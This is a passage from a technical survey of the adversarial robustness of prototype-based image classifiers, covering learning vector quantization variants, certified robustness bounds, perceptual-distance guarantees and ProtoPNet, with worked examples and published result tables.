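Suppose class A has its prototype at (0, 0), class B has its prototype at (10, 0), and the classifier rejects anything more than 3 away from both. A photograph with features at (5, 40) is about 40 away from each, so the classifier rejects it. An image of class A has features at (1, 0). Without the rejection rule, an attacker who moves the features slightly more than 4 units, past (5, 0), gets the label B. With the rule, the attacker must move them 6 units, to (7, 0), before the classifier accepts the image as B. The rule makes this attack harder, but the classifier now stops giving the correct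 label A once the features have moved more than 2 units. Robust accuracy counts a rejected image as an error, so by that measure the rule makes the classifier less robust. These distances are between features, so the change to the image itself may still be tiny.

Rejection can also make random noise a bigger problem. In the earlier example with raw pixels, Gaussian noise increased the distances to two prototypes to about 9.8 and 11.6 without changing which one was nearest. A rule that rejects any input more than 9 away from every prototype would leave the image unlabeled.

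Tests of OpenMax show a similar gap between rejecting foreign images and withstanding attacks. This method, introduced in 2016, changes the output of an ordinary network so that it can label an image "unknown". According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), OpenMax can reject unknown images and is more robust to adversarial examples than softmax, but it doesn't withstand sophisticated attacks.

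Some researchers have tried to use rejection directly against attacks. Sourati and colleagues cite one such attempt from 2022 as further evidence that prototype networks are robust. In it, Soares, Angelov and Suri, in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, start from the idea that a perturbed image is less similar to its nearest prototype than a clean one. They compute features with an existing image network and choose typical training images as prototypes. With d as the distance to a prototype and σ as the spread of the data around it, the similarity is

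1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

The system keeps a running average of a score based on these similarities. If an image's score is more than a set number of standard deviations below the average, the system flags the image as a possible attack. Otherwise it assigns a class.

Soares and colleagues tested the system on photographs known to be easy to attack. They report detection rates, which they define as the share of images that the system correctly judges to be attacked or not. The rates were 89.9% on clean images and between 66.1% and 74.1% under FGSM and PGD attacks. Seven ordinary networks, which have no detector, fell to zero under PGD, but their numbers are for classification and come from another paper. A system could score well on detection without classifying any attacked image correctly.

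The detection rate also rose with the size of the perturbation. Under PGD, it was 66.1% for the smallest perturbations and 70.8% for ones four times as large. Classification normally gets worse as perturbations grow, but a detector has the most trouble with small ones, which people can't see. Soares and colleagues also don't describe an attack that tries to change the label while keeping the similarity high, which an attacker who knew about the detector would try.

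Detection is still useful if a person can look at the flagged images, but it may not be much easier than classifying perturbed images correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works for all perturbations up to size ε could be turned into a classifier that is similarly robust up to ε/2.

The reason is easiest to see for a perfect detector. Suppose a system accepts every clean image and labels it correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every image within ε of a clean one. Given an image at most ε/2 from its clean original, we can find its class by searching all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts. The search will succeed because the original is among them. Any other accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct too. The search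 would take impractically long, but it shows that perfect detection can't be much easier in principle than robust classification.

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported detection rates would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a good reason to suspect that stronger attacks would get past those detectors.

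## Prototypes stored as images: learning vector quantization under attack

Researchers called learning vector quantization robust long before they tested it. In their 2018 paper on prototype layers, Saralajew and colleagues wrote that prototype methods "are known for being robust and interpretable", but gave no numerical results. A year later, the same group attacked three versions of the method on MNIST digits in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019). All three take the raw image as input, with no deep embedding network to enlarge a perturbation. Two versions did well, and the third did worse than every other model in the test.

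### The cost and the three distances

GLVQ learns its prototypes by minimising a cost. With d⁺ and d⁻ again as the distances to the nearest right-class and wrong-class prototypes, each training image contributes

μ = ((d⁺)² − (d⁻)²) / ((d⁺)² + (d⁻)²)

This number lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the input is classified correctly. In the earlier example with prototypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the input at (3, 4) has squared distances of 25 and 65, so it contributes −40/90 = −0.44. An input at (3, 0) contributes −40/58 = −0.69, although both inputs are 2 away from the boundary. Training therefore favors a large difference between the squared distances relative to their sum, which is related to robustness but not the same as it.

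The three versions differ in how they measure distance. Plain GLVQ uses the Euclidean distance between pixels. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) first multiplies the difference between image and prototype by a matrix Ω, which it learns together with the prototypes:

‖Ω(x − w)‖²

*A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) explains that Euclidean distance works poorly when features have different scales or are correlated, because it treats all directions alike. The matrix can give more weight to the directions that distinguish the classes.

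In generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), each prototype is a flat surface instead of a single point. The surface contains every image made by adding some combination of 12 learned directions of change to one image. An input's distance to the prototype is the Euclidean distance to the nearest point on the surface. A prototype for the digit 1 could therefore include versions that lean left or right. Moving an image by a length r changes its distance to the surface by at most r, so the margin argument holds for GTLVQ in pixel space, as it does for GLVQ.

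### Nine attacks on handwritten digits

Saralajew and colleagues trained the models on 60,000 digits and attacked them on all 10,000 test digits. One baseline was a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The other was a network by Madry and colleagues, trained on adversarial images with perturbations of ℓ∞ size up to 0.3. Saralajew and colleagues considered it the most robust model for MNIST at the time.

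They used five white-box and four black-box attacks. For each image and norm, they kept the smallest perturbation any attack found, counting it as zero if the model misclassified the original image. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they measured ℓ0, the number of changed pixels. Each cell below gives the median perturbation needed, followed by robust accuracy at the stated limit.

| Classifier (prototypes per class) | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, limit 1.5 | ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | ℓ0, limit 12 pixels |
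|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99% | 1.5; 50% | 0.12; 0% | 19; 73% |
| Adversarially trained network | 99% | 1.5; 52% | 0.38; 93% | 4; 1% |
| GLVQ (1) | 83% | 1.5; 49% | 0.11; 2% | 22; 64% |
| GLVQ (128) | 95% | 2.1; 68% | 0.19; 5% | 32; 79% |
| GMLVQ (1) | 88% | 0.5; 3% | 0.03; 0% | 3; 6% |
| GMLVQ (49) | 93% | 0.6; 3% | 0.04; 0% | 6; 18% |
| GTLVQ (1) | 95% | 2.1; 68% | 0.17; 3% | 34; 80% |
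| GTLVQ (10) | 97% | 2.2; 77% | 0.19; 4% | 35; 85% |

GLVQ with many prototypes and both GTLVQ models were more robust than the convolutional network in every norm, though less accurate on clean digits. But under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 they were almost always wrong, while the adversarially trained network was still right 93% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues' conclusion that GLVQ and GTLVQ are on par with the most robust neural networks holds only for ℓ2 and ℓ0, where they compared them with a network trained for a different norm. The comparison also leaves out another robust network for MNIST, which Schott and colleagues proposed in the paper that supplied most of the test setup.

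The attacks were weak by present standards. Saralajew and colleagues ran them with default settings and did not use the Carlini-Wagner attack or PGD with random restarts, which Khan and colleagues describe as the standard reference attack for ℓ∞. AutoAttack did not exist yet. For ℓ2, Voráček and Hein later computed the exact robust accuracy of another GLVQ model and got 69.7% at the same limit of 1.5. No attack within that limit could push that model's accuracy lower, so the 68% in the table is probably about right. For ℓ∞, GLVQ with 128 prototypes kept 43% accuracy under the single-step FGSM but only 9% under an attack that takes many small steps. All the ℓ∞ attacks combined reduced it to 5%, so a better attack could hardly change the conclusion. The ℓ0 results are the least certain because they rest on two black-box attacks. A stronger ℓ2 attack might also lower the convolutional network's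 50%, which would make the prototype models compare better.

The adversarially trained network shows why it is useful to test with several kinds of attack. The many-step white-box attack left it with 94% accuracy at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, but a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced its accuracy to 52%. Saralajew and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains the difference.

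Two of the black-box attacks make changes that don't depend on the model's gradients, so they are close to tests of random noise. One sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white. The median number of pixels needed was 188 for GLVQ with 128 prototypes and 65 for the convolutional network, but only 17 for GMLVQ with 49 prototypes and for the adversarially trained network. The other attack blurs the image, and the models barely differed on it. The blur needed to fool GMLVQ had a median length of 6.2 or 6.3, compared with 6.4 for the convolutional network. Testing only blur would make GMLVQ look as robust as the other models, although an attacker can fool it with a perturbation less than a tenth as long as the blur.

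Increasing the number of prototypes per class from 1 to 128 raised GLVQ's ℓ2 robust accuracy from 49% to 68%. Part of this gain came from better accuracy on clean digits, but the share of correctly classified digits that stayed correct under attack also rose, from about 59% to 72%. GTLVQ gained less, perhaps because a single surface already covers much of the variation within a digit class. GMLVQ's ℓ2 robust accuracy stayed at 3%.

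The adversarial images also looked different. For GLVQ and GTLVQ, many looked like a blend of the original digit and another one. To fool GLVQ about a 4 by changing few pixels, the attack had to draw something like the horizontal bar of a 2, and for GTLVQ it had to close the top of the 4 into the ring of a 9. This happens because the shortest way across the boundary between the right digit's prototype w⁺ and another digit's prototype w⁻ is in the direction w⁻ − w⁺, which adds the ink of the other digit and removes the ink of the right one. If a person also finds the result ambiguous, changing the label is hardly a mistake. But Saralajew and colleagues judged the images' appearance from a small set of examples and did not ask other people to label them.

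### Why the learned matrix made things worse

Like GLVQ, GMLVQ compares inputs with prototypes, and its training favours a large margin. With one prototype per class, both are linear classifiers on the same pixels, but GLVQ has an ℓ2 robust accuracy of 49% and GMLVQ has 3%. The difference comes entirely from where training put the boundaries.

Suppose class A has a prototype at (0, 0) and class B has one at (10, 1). The first feature varies a lot within each class, while the second stays close to 0 in class A and close to 1 in class B. An input of class A at (6, 0) has squared distances of 36 to the A prototype and 17 to the B prototype, so GLVQ misclassifies it as B. Now let Ω multiply the second feature by 20. The squared distances become 36 and 416, and the input is classified correctly. A learned matrix can improve accuracy in this way, and with one prototype per class, GMLVQ was more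 accurate than GLVQ on clean digits (88% versus 83%).

But the matrix makes another input of class A, at (3, 0), almost four times easier to attack. Without the matrix, the boundary is 2.04 away. With it, the attacker only has to raise the second feature from 0 to 0.55. After stretching, that feature is 11 for the attacked input and 20 for the B prototype, so the squared distances to the A and B prototypes are 3² + 11² = 130 and 7² + 9² = 130, a tie. Yet the matrix improves the original input's contribution to the training loss from −0.69 to −0.96.

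The margin formula overstates robustness unless one corrects for the stretching. After the matrix is applied, the distances from (3, 0) are 3 and 21.2, so the margin rises from 2.04 to 9.1. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is 20 here. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a guaranteed radius of 9.1 / 20 = 0.45, a little below the true radius of 0.55.

Saralajew and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They add that GMLVQ tends to flatten most directions and rely on a few, which helps accuracy but distorts distances. In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) point out that GMLVQ can still be expected to be robust if the perturbation is also measured with the learned distance. The change of 0.55 in the example then counts as 11. Their point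 is correct but doesn't help against an attacker limited by how much the pixels change.

The same thing happens with other learned distances. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, studied classifiers that use the training images themselves as prototypes, and computed the smallest successful perturbation exactly, so the strength of the attack is not in doubt. These are their MNIST results as robust accuracy at three ℓ2 sizes:

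| Distance | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 96.7% | 88.8% | 72.6% | 47.9% |
| Neighbourhood components analysis | 97.5% | 86.0% | 54.8% | 16.1% |
| Large margin nearest neighbor | 96.8% | 35.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Matrix trained for robustness | 97.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

Neighbourhood components analysis and large margin nearest neighbor are two established ways to learn a matrix. The margin in large margin nearest neighbor is measured in the learned distance, and it gave almost no protection in pixel space. The last row shows Wang and colleagues' method, which trains the matrix to increase a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation of the original pixels. It did better than Euclidean distance on both clean and attacked digits. So a learned matrix does not have to make a classifier fragile if training accounts for how the attacker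 measures changes.

### Low confidence instead of correct labels

The radial basis function network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014 also compared raw pixels with stored centres. In its simplest form, such a network gives a class with centre c the probability

exp(−β ‖x − c‖²)

where β sets how fast the probability falls with distance. This is why the network's average confidence was only 1.2% on the adversarial digits it got wrong, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

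The network's 44.6% accuracy on adversarial digits is weak evidence of robustness because the attack, FGSM, takes only one step. A single-step attack can greatly overstate the robustness of a distance-based classifier, as GLVQ's fall from 43% to 9% under a many-step attack shows. The network's low confidence might not hold under a stronger attack either. An attacker could cause a confident mistake by repeatedly adjusting the input towards a centre of the wrong class, although this would need a larger perturbation.

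Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the network on adversarial digits made for a different neural network. It made the same mistake on 16.0% of the digits that had fooled the other network, while a plain linear classifier did so on 54.6%. Similarly, *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that relatively few adversarial images carry over between deeper versions of the network and ordinary convolutional networks. This makes it harder for a black-box attacker to succeed with images prepared on another model, but it is little evidence of robustness to a white-box attack.

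Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deeper networks of this kind, but every one that resisted perturbations had a high error even on its training images. They explain that a unit that responds only near one point in pixel space cannot recognise the same thing after a significant transformation.

### From digits to photographs

Pixel distance has the same weakness in GLVQ. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall moves one pixel to the right, one column of 20 pixels goes dark and another goes light, which changes the image by a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. That is three times the median perturbation that changed GLVQ's label in the attacks, yet nobody would read the digit differently. MNIST digits are centred and of similar size, so prototypes can still classify them, especially with 128 per class. Objects in photographs also vary in position, lighting and background.

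Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann found that on CIFAR-10, GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class classified only 48.6% of clean photographs correctly, and GTLVQ 59.5%. A neural network in the same comparison, trained on noisy images, reached 80.5%. The 2019 attacks covered only MNIST, so robustness was found only on centred, nearly black-and-white digits. Deep networks make prototype classifiers more accurate on photographs, but they can amplify small changes to the input, just as GMLVQ's matrix does.

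## Guarantees computed from the distances

The 2019 attacks on GLVQ set only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded more often. A year later, Saralajew and colleagues used the margin to set a lower limit. If the classifier labels an input correctly with a margin above ε, no perturbation up to size ε can change that label. The share of test inputs that pass this check is the certified robust accuracy. A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between this figure and its accuracy under the best known attack.

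### A guarantee for one extra operation

A prototype classifier needs only one extra arithmetic operation per input to compute the margin, whereas certifying an ordinary network takes far more computation. One method bounds the outputs a network could give for a perturbed input. Saralajew and colleagues estimate that doing this for one MNIST digit takes as much computation as running the network at least 749 times. Another method, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. It took about 100,000 runs of the network, or 15 seconds, to certify one CIFAR-10 photograph. GLVQ certified all 10,000 test photographs in the same time.

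Saralajew and colleagues proved the guarantee for any distance that comes from a seminorm. A seminorm measures length and obeys the triangle inequality, but it may give some changes a length of zero. GMLVQ's learned matrix is an example, since it can ignore some directions completely. The guarantee covers only perturbations measured with the same seminorm. In general, no larger multiple of the margin would be safe, because the margin is exact when the input coincides with a prototype, as they show in their supplement.

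Matching the distance to the attack made a large difference. In the 2019 tests, GLVQ compared images by Euclidean distance and kept only 5% accuracy on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. In 2020, the group trained a version that used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel. This version classified 96.3% of clean digits correctly. At the same attack size, its certified robust accuracy was 79.4% and PGD reduced its accuracy to 83.6%, so its true robust accuracy was between those two numbers. The earlier low accuracy therefore came from the mismatch between distance and attack, and a prototype classifier can withstand ℓ∞ attacks on digits.

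To enlarge the margins, one can train on the loss

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε)

which is zero once the margin reaches ε. The input at (3, 4) in the running example has distances of 5 and 8.06. With ε = 1.5 it adds nothing to the loss, but with ε = 2 it adds 0.94, and training pushes the prototypes to increase its margin. Saralajew and colleagues found that the older GLVQ cost often gave higher certified accuracy anyway, at almost every attack size, although it has no target ε. The certified accuracy also kept improving after the accuracy on clean digits had levelled off, so they advise against stopping training at that point.

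Saralajew and colleagues compared GLVQ with robust soft learning vector quantization (RSLVQ), which turns squared distances into softmax probabilities and trains on those, much as Yang and colleagues did with embeddings. RSLVQ was more accurate on clean digits, at 98.3%, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which doesn't aim for a large margin. However, RSLVQ as they define it uses Euclidean distance, and GLVQ with Euclidean distance also failed almost completely at this attack size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the distance. They also chose the number of prototypes differently, by certified accuracy for GLVQ and by clean accuracy for RSLVQ.

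Because computing the margin takes little computation, a system could check it for every image it receives and reject those with a margin of 0.3 or less. If an accepted image is an attacked version of some original, and the attack was no larger than 0.3, the classifier would give the original the same label. But the system would also reject about 20% of clean digits. Many of these are ambiguous, such as nines that lie close to a prototype of a four. An attacker could still cause rejections, since a perturbation of size 0.2 may reduce a margin from 0.4 to 0.2.

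### The exact smallest perturbation

The margin can be much smaller than the distance to the boundary. Voráček and Hein compared the two on MNIST, using a classifier with 400 prototypes per class. The average margin on the test digits was 0.39, while the smallest successful perturbation averaged 1.99, about five times as large. They also recalculated the robustness of a Euclidean GLVQ classifier that Saralajew and colleagues had trained. For perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 1.58, the margin certified 34.4% of the digits, but the exact robust accuracy was 67.1%. The margin, which takes less compute, therefore failed to certify almost half of the digits on which the classifier was robust.

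The calculation starts with the distance to the boundary between one prototype of the right class and one of a wrong class, ((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²) / (2D). D depends on the attack. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the ordinary distance between the prototypes. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of their absolute differences across all features. For ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, it is their largest absolute difference in any one feature.

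Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (6, 8) and the input is at (3, 0). The squared distances are 9 and 73, so the numerator is 64. An ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation of size 64/20 = 3.2 to reach the boundary. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change both features by the full amount, needs only 64/28 ≈ 2.29. An ℓ1 attacker does best to change only the second feature and needs 64/16 = 4.

One classifier can thus have guarantees in several norms. The margin gives much weaker guarantees when the attack is measured in a different norm from the classifier's distance. A Euclidean margin also holds for ℓ1 attacks, but for ℓ∞ attacks one has to divide it by the square root of the number of features, which is 28 for an MNIST digit. Saralajew and colleagues themselves think that converted guarantees are often too weak in practice.

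With several prototypes per class, this formula gives only a lower bound. In the earlier example with class A prototypes at (0, 0) and (6, 8), a class B prototype at (10, 0), and an input at (3, 4), the exact distance was 2.5. The boundary between (0, 0) and B is 2 away, and the boundary between (6, 8) and B is 2.24 away. An attacker must cross both boundaries to change the class, so 2.24 is a valid lower bound, and it is tighter than the margin of 1.53.

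It falls short of 2.5 because the nearest point on the second boundary, (4, 2), is still closest to the prototype at (0, 0) and is therefore labelled A. The exact answer takes more work to compute because the point has to satisfy the conditions for all prototypes of the correct class at once.

Voráček and Hein reduce that work by calculating the lower bounds first. If the point that gives the bound also satisfies the remaining conditions, the bound is exact and no optimisation is needed. This happened for about a third of the correctly classified digits under ℓ2 attacks. For the rest, the bounds ruled out nearly all of the 3,600 wrong-class prototypes, leaving fewer than two problems to solve per digit on average. Exact certification took about half a second per digit. Calculating only the lower bounds took 33 seconds for all 10,000 digits, and they averaged 1.96, close to the exact average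 of 1.99.

These bounds also use the fact that brightness must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker cannot make a black pixel any darker, so some of the shortest ways across a boundary lead to points that are not images. Without this restriction, the average bound was 1.86.

Exact calculation is feasible under Euclidean distance because the boundary between two prototypes is flat. The points closer to a given wrong-class prototype than to all right-class ones form a region with flat sides, and standard methods can find the nearest point in it. Under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance, the boundaries have bends. Voráček and Hein proved that the exact problem is then NP-hard for all three kinds of attack, except that ℓ∞ attacks remain tractable under ℓ1 distance.

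Bounds can still be good enough in such cases. For the ℓ∞ version of GLVQ from 2020, a better lower bound raised the certified accuracy from 79.4% to 80.8%, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack from 83.6% with PGD to 81.0%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 80.8% and 81.0%. PGD alone had overestimated it by about 2.6 percentage points.

Voráček and Hein also used the lower bound to train their classifier, PNPC, by adjusting its prototypes to increase the average bound over all training images. They capped each image's contribution, because otherwise a few images could gain very large margins at the expense of many others. The bound is negative for misclassified images, so increasing it brings them closer to the correct side of the boundary.

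PNPC classified 97.3% of clean digits correctly and had an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58. GLVQ had 95.8% and 67.1%. Part of the gain may come from having more prototypes, since PNPC had 400 per class and GLVQ 256. Classifying by the nearest of all 60,000 training images gave 96.9% and 47.3%, so a few thousand learned prototypes were more robust than the full training set and took less storage.

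For small perturbations, the three methods are much closer. At an ℓ1 size of 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white, the certified accuracy was 96.2% for PNPC, 94.2% for GLVQ and 95.0% for the nearest training image. All three figures are within two percentage points of the accuracy on clean digits, so they are weak evidence of how the methods cope with a serious attack.

### How prototypes compare with certified networks

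Voráček and Hein compared these results with neural networks that had deterministic certificates. Three of the networks, GloRob, LocLip and OrthConv, rely on limiting how far the network can stretch a perturbation. These are the results on MNIST at an ℓ2 size of 1.58:

| Classifier | Certified | Under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 73.0% | 73.0% | 97.3% |
| GLVQ | 67.1% | 67.1% | 95.8% |
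| GloRob | 62.8% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| OrthConv | 61.0% | 75.5% | 98.1% |
| LocLip | 55.8% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

PNPC has the highest certified accuracy, but all three networks did better than PNPC under attack, so they may well be more robust. For GloRob, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 62.8% and 81.9%. The attacks on GloRob and LocLip were weaker than AutoAttack, so stronger attacks might narrow their ranges. The table shows that more can be proved about PNPC, because its boundaries are simple enough to calculate exactly. This matters to someone who needs a proof, but it is not evidence that comparing inputs with prototypes makes a classifier harder to fool.

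The same caution applies to a test in which the attacker could choose among fairly small ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. PNPC had an exact robust accuracy of 85.8%, although it was not trained for several norms. A network trained specifically for several norms had a certified accuracy of 79.2% but an accuracy of 87.6% under attack.

Randomized smoothing certified more digits than PNPC at some perturbation sizes. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, one smoothed network certified 81.8% of digits, compared with 75.5% for PNPC. At size 2, that network certified none, while PNPC certified 56.1%. A version with more noise certified 44.9% at size 2 but was less accurate on clean digits.

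Networks did clearly better against ℓ∞ attacks, even on MNIST. For attacks of size 0.3, the best prototype classifier had a certified accuracy of 80.8%, and the best network had 93.1%. That network also uses distances, since each unit computes the ℓ∞ distance to stored weights, but it has many layers of these units and is not a prototype classifier.

On CIFAR-10, prototypes stored as images were not competitive, as Voráček and Hein had expected. PNPC classified 49.2% of clean photographs correctly and was certified correct on 41.9% for perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. LocLip's corresponding figures were 77.4% and 60.7%. PNPC had far fewer correct answers to start with, though it lost a smaller share of them.

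These network results date from 2022 or earlier. Khan and colleagues repeat in 2026 that PNPC had the best certified ℓ2 accuracy on MNIST among deterministic methods, but they are describing the 2022 comparison, which does not show whether PNPC would still beat the newest networks. On CIFAR-10, and for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, prototypes were already behind in 2022, and any progress on certified networks since then would have raised the accuracy they need to match.

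### When several similarities share the decision

The guarantees so far apply to classifiers that use only the nearest prototype. In 2024, Saralajew and colleagues derived a guarantee for Classification-by-Components (CBC), their last layer with probabilities as weights. In CBC, the similarities to all prototypes contribute to each class score, as in the radial basis function networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, but the absence of a pattern can also count as evidence. For example, the absence of closed loops can support the digit 7.

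The argument is simplest if only the presence of patterns counts. A perturbation of length r multiplies each similarity exp(−d/σ) by a factor between exp(−r/σ) and exp(r/σ). A class score with positive weights can shrink or grow by at most the same factors. If p is the score of the right class and q the highest score of any other class, the label is safe as long as

r < (σ/2) ln(p/q)

In the running example with distances of 5 and 8.06, let σ be 2 and let each class use only its own prototype. The scores are then 0.082 and 0.018. Their ratio is 4.6, and the formula gives a radius of 1.53, which equals the old margin. Using the difference between the scores instead of their ratio would give a much smaller radius. The difference is 0.064, and the earlier argument that it can shrink by at most 2r/σ would guarantee a radius of only 0.064. If the classifier also counts the absence of patterns,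 the radius follows from a quadratic equation. If the prototypes have different values of σ, the smallest one determines the guarantee.

Many networks use the squared distance instead, which gives the bell-shaped Gaussian similarity. This weakens the guarantee, because the same perturbation changes a squared distance more when the prototype is far away. Saralajew and colleagues account for this by including the distance to the farthest prototype in the formula. In the example, the guaranteed radius falls from 1.53 to 1.04. Adding a third class with a prototype 30 away from the input would reduce it to 0.33, although the boundary between A and B would still be 2 away.

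Since the formula gives a positive number for correctly classified inputs and a negative one for misclassified inputs, it can also serve as a training loss. Saralajew and colleagues tested it on MNIST, using only 20 prototypes in total and AutoAttack with an ℓ2 size of 1. These are some of their average results over five runs:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
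| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| GTLVQ | 94.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% |
| CBC, squared distance | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| CBC, squared distance, robustness loss | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| CBC, plain distance | 77.6% | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| CBC, plain distance, robustness loss | 83.7% | 61.3% | 35.0% |

With squared distances, the robustness loss raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 68.1% to 62.8%. With plain distances, it improved all three numbers, but the improvement seems to have depended on giving each prototype its own σ. When all prototypes shared one σ, certified accuracy was 36.0% with ordinary training and 35.1% with the robustness loss.

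The figures in the certified column mostly reflect how tight each formula is. GLVQ's 32.3% comes from the margin, and an exact calculation could bring it much closer to the 59.6% accuracy that GLVQ kept under AutoAttack. An ordinary radial basis function network with unconstrained weights had no certificate, yet it kept 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than GLVQ. Saralajew and colleagues say they don't know why classifiers not trained for robustness did so well.

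For prototypes that are flat surfaces, as in GTLVQ, the guaranteed radius is halved because the proof allows a perturbation of length r to change the distance to a surface by up to 2r. The halving is unnecessary, since that distance can change by at most r. CBC with such surfaces and squared distances kept 84.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result in that comparison, but its certified accuracy was 0.0%. Removing the halving would give a larger radius for every correctly classified digit, though the squared distances would still weaken the guarantee.

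The guarantee covers changes to an image's pixels only when CBC compares the raw image with its prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues also put CBC on top of deep networks to recognise birds, cars and pets. In that setup, the guarantee covers only changes to the network's embedding of the image, so the accuracy they report on those photographs is not guaranteed to hold when pixels are altered.

### Certified in a perceptual distance

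Voráček and Hein used a deep network and kept a guarantee by measuring the perturbation with LPIPS, a distance meant to match how similar two pictures look to people. LPIPS passes both pictures through a fixed image network, here AlexNet. At each position in several layers, it scales the network's activations to the same length. The distance between the pictures is the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

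A prototype classifier can store its prototypes as such lists and compare them by Euclidean distance. The earlier bounds then apply unchanged, as long as the perturbation is also measured in LPIPS. Voráček and Hein tightened them further by using the fact that AlexNet's scaled activations have a fixed length and no negative values. No image can produce activations that break these rules, so the bound can ignore points that do.

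On CIFAR-10, this classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Its accuracy under an attack designed for LPIPS was 70.3%. For comparison, Voráček and Hein cite a larger network that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained on perceptual attacks in 2021. That network had a clean accuracy of 71.6% and an accuracy under attack of 9.8%, far below the prototype classifier's certified accuracy.

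But the prototype classifier had an advantage in this test because it makes its decision with the same distance that limits the attacker. A small perturbation in LPIPS is by definition a small change to the vector the classifier compares with its prototypes. The other network computes its own features, which may change a lot even when the LPIPS distance is small. The result shows the benefit of matching the distance to the attack, as with the ℓ∞ version of GLVQ, but the test doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of using prototypes.

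The guarantee is that the label stays the same for every picture whose AlexNet activations are close enough to those of the original. These can include pictures whose pixels differ greatly from the original's. For example, a slight shift of the whole scene may change many pixels considerably but hardly affect the activations. Pixel-based guarantees usually don't cover such large pixel changes.

The LPIPS guarantee does not ensure robustness to small changes in pixels, because AlexNet is an ordinary network with no useful limit on how much it can amplify them. A change too faint to notice may produce very different activations and so count as a large perturbation in LPIPS. When Voráček and Hein attacked the pixels directly, accuracy fell to 49% at an ℓ∞ size of 1/255, to 23% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255, the standard limit for CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 attacks, it was 51% at size 0.14 and zero at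 size 1.

Under the attack at 8/255, the classifier got every photograph wrong, including the 40.5% with a certificate. Since the certificates are valid, the attack must have moved the activations of those photographs beyond the certified radius with changes that a person would hardly see. LPIPS therefore doesn't match human judgment for changes chosen to mislead the network behind it, though it may for ordinary distortions. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that training against LPIPS attacks also gave their network some protection against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The prototype classifier was much more robust than theirs to changes measured in LPIPS but less robust to changes measured in pixels, so robustness in a perceptual distance does not reliably carry over to the changes that most attacks make.

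## ProtoPNet under crafted noise and image compression

Deep prototype classifiers can also compare parts of an image instead of the whole. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers have since developed many variants, known as part-prototype networks. To identify a bird, ProtoPNet finds the places in a photograph that most resemble its prototypes, such as the head of a particular species. It then shows the user each place next to the training image that the prototype came from, so the user can check whether a slightly altered image still matches the same prototypes.

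### How ProtoPNet scores an image

A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, for instance 7 by 7, each of which mainly describes one region. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity between a grid vector z and a prototype p as

log( (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε) )

where ε is a small number that keeps the result finite. The prototype's score is its highest similarity anywhere in the grid. A linear layer combines the scores of all prototypes, starting with positive weights for a class's own prototypes and negative weights for the others. Late in training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from the training images of its class, so that users can look at the corresponding piece of a real photograph.

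The logarithm makes the best matches the most fragile. Hoffmann and colleagues call a similarity of 4 very high, and it corresponds to a distance of about 0.019 if ε is negligible. Moving that grid vector 0.08 further away lowers the similarity from 4.0 to 2.4, while the same shift at a distance of 1 lowers it only from 0.69 to 0.66. The embedding network may also amplify changes to the image before this step, so a faint change can be enough to spoil a close match.

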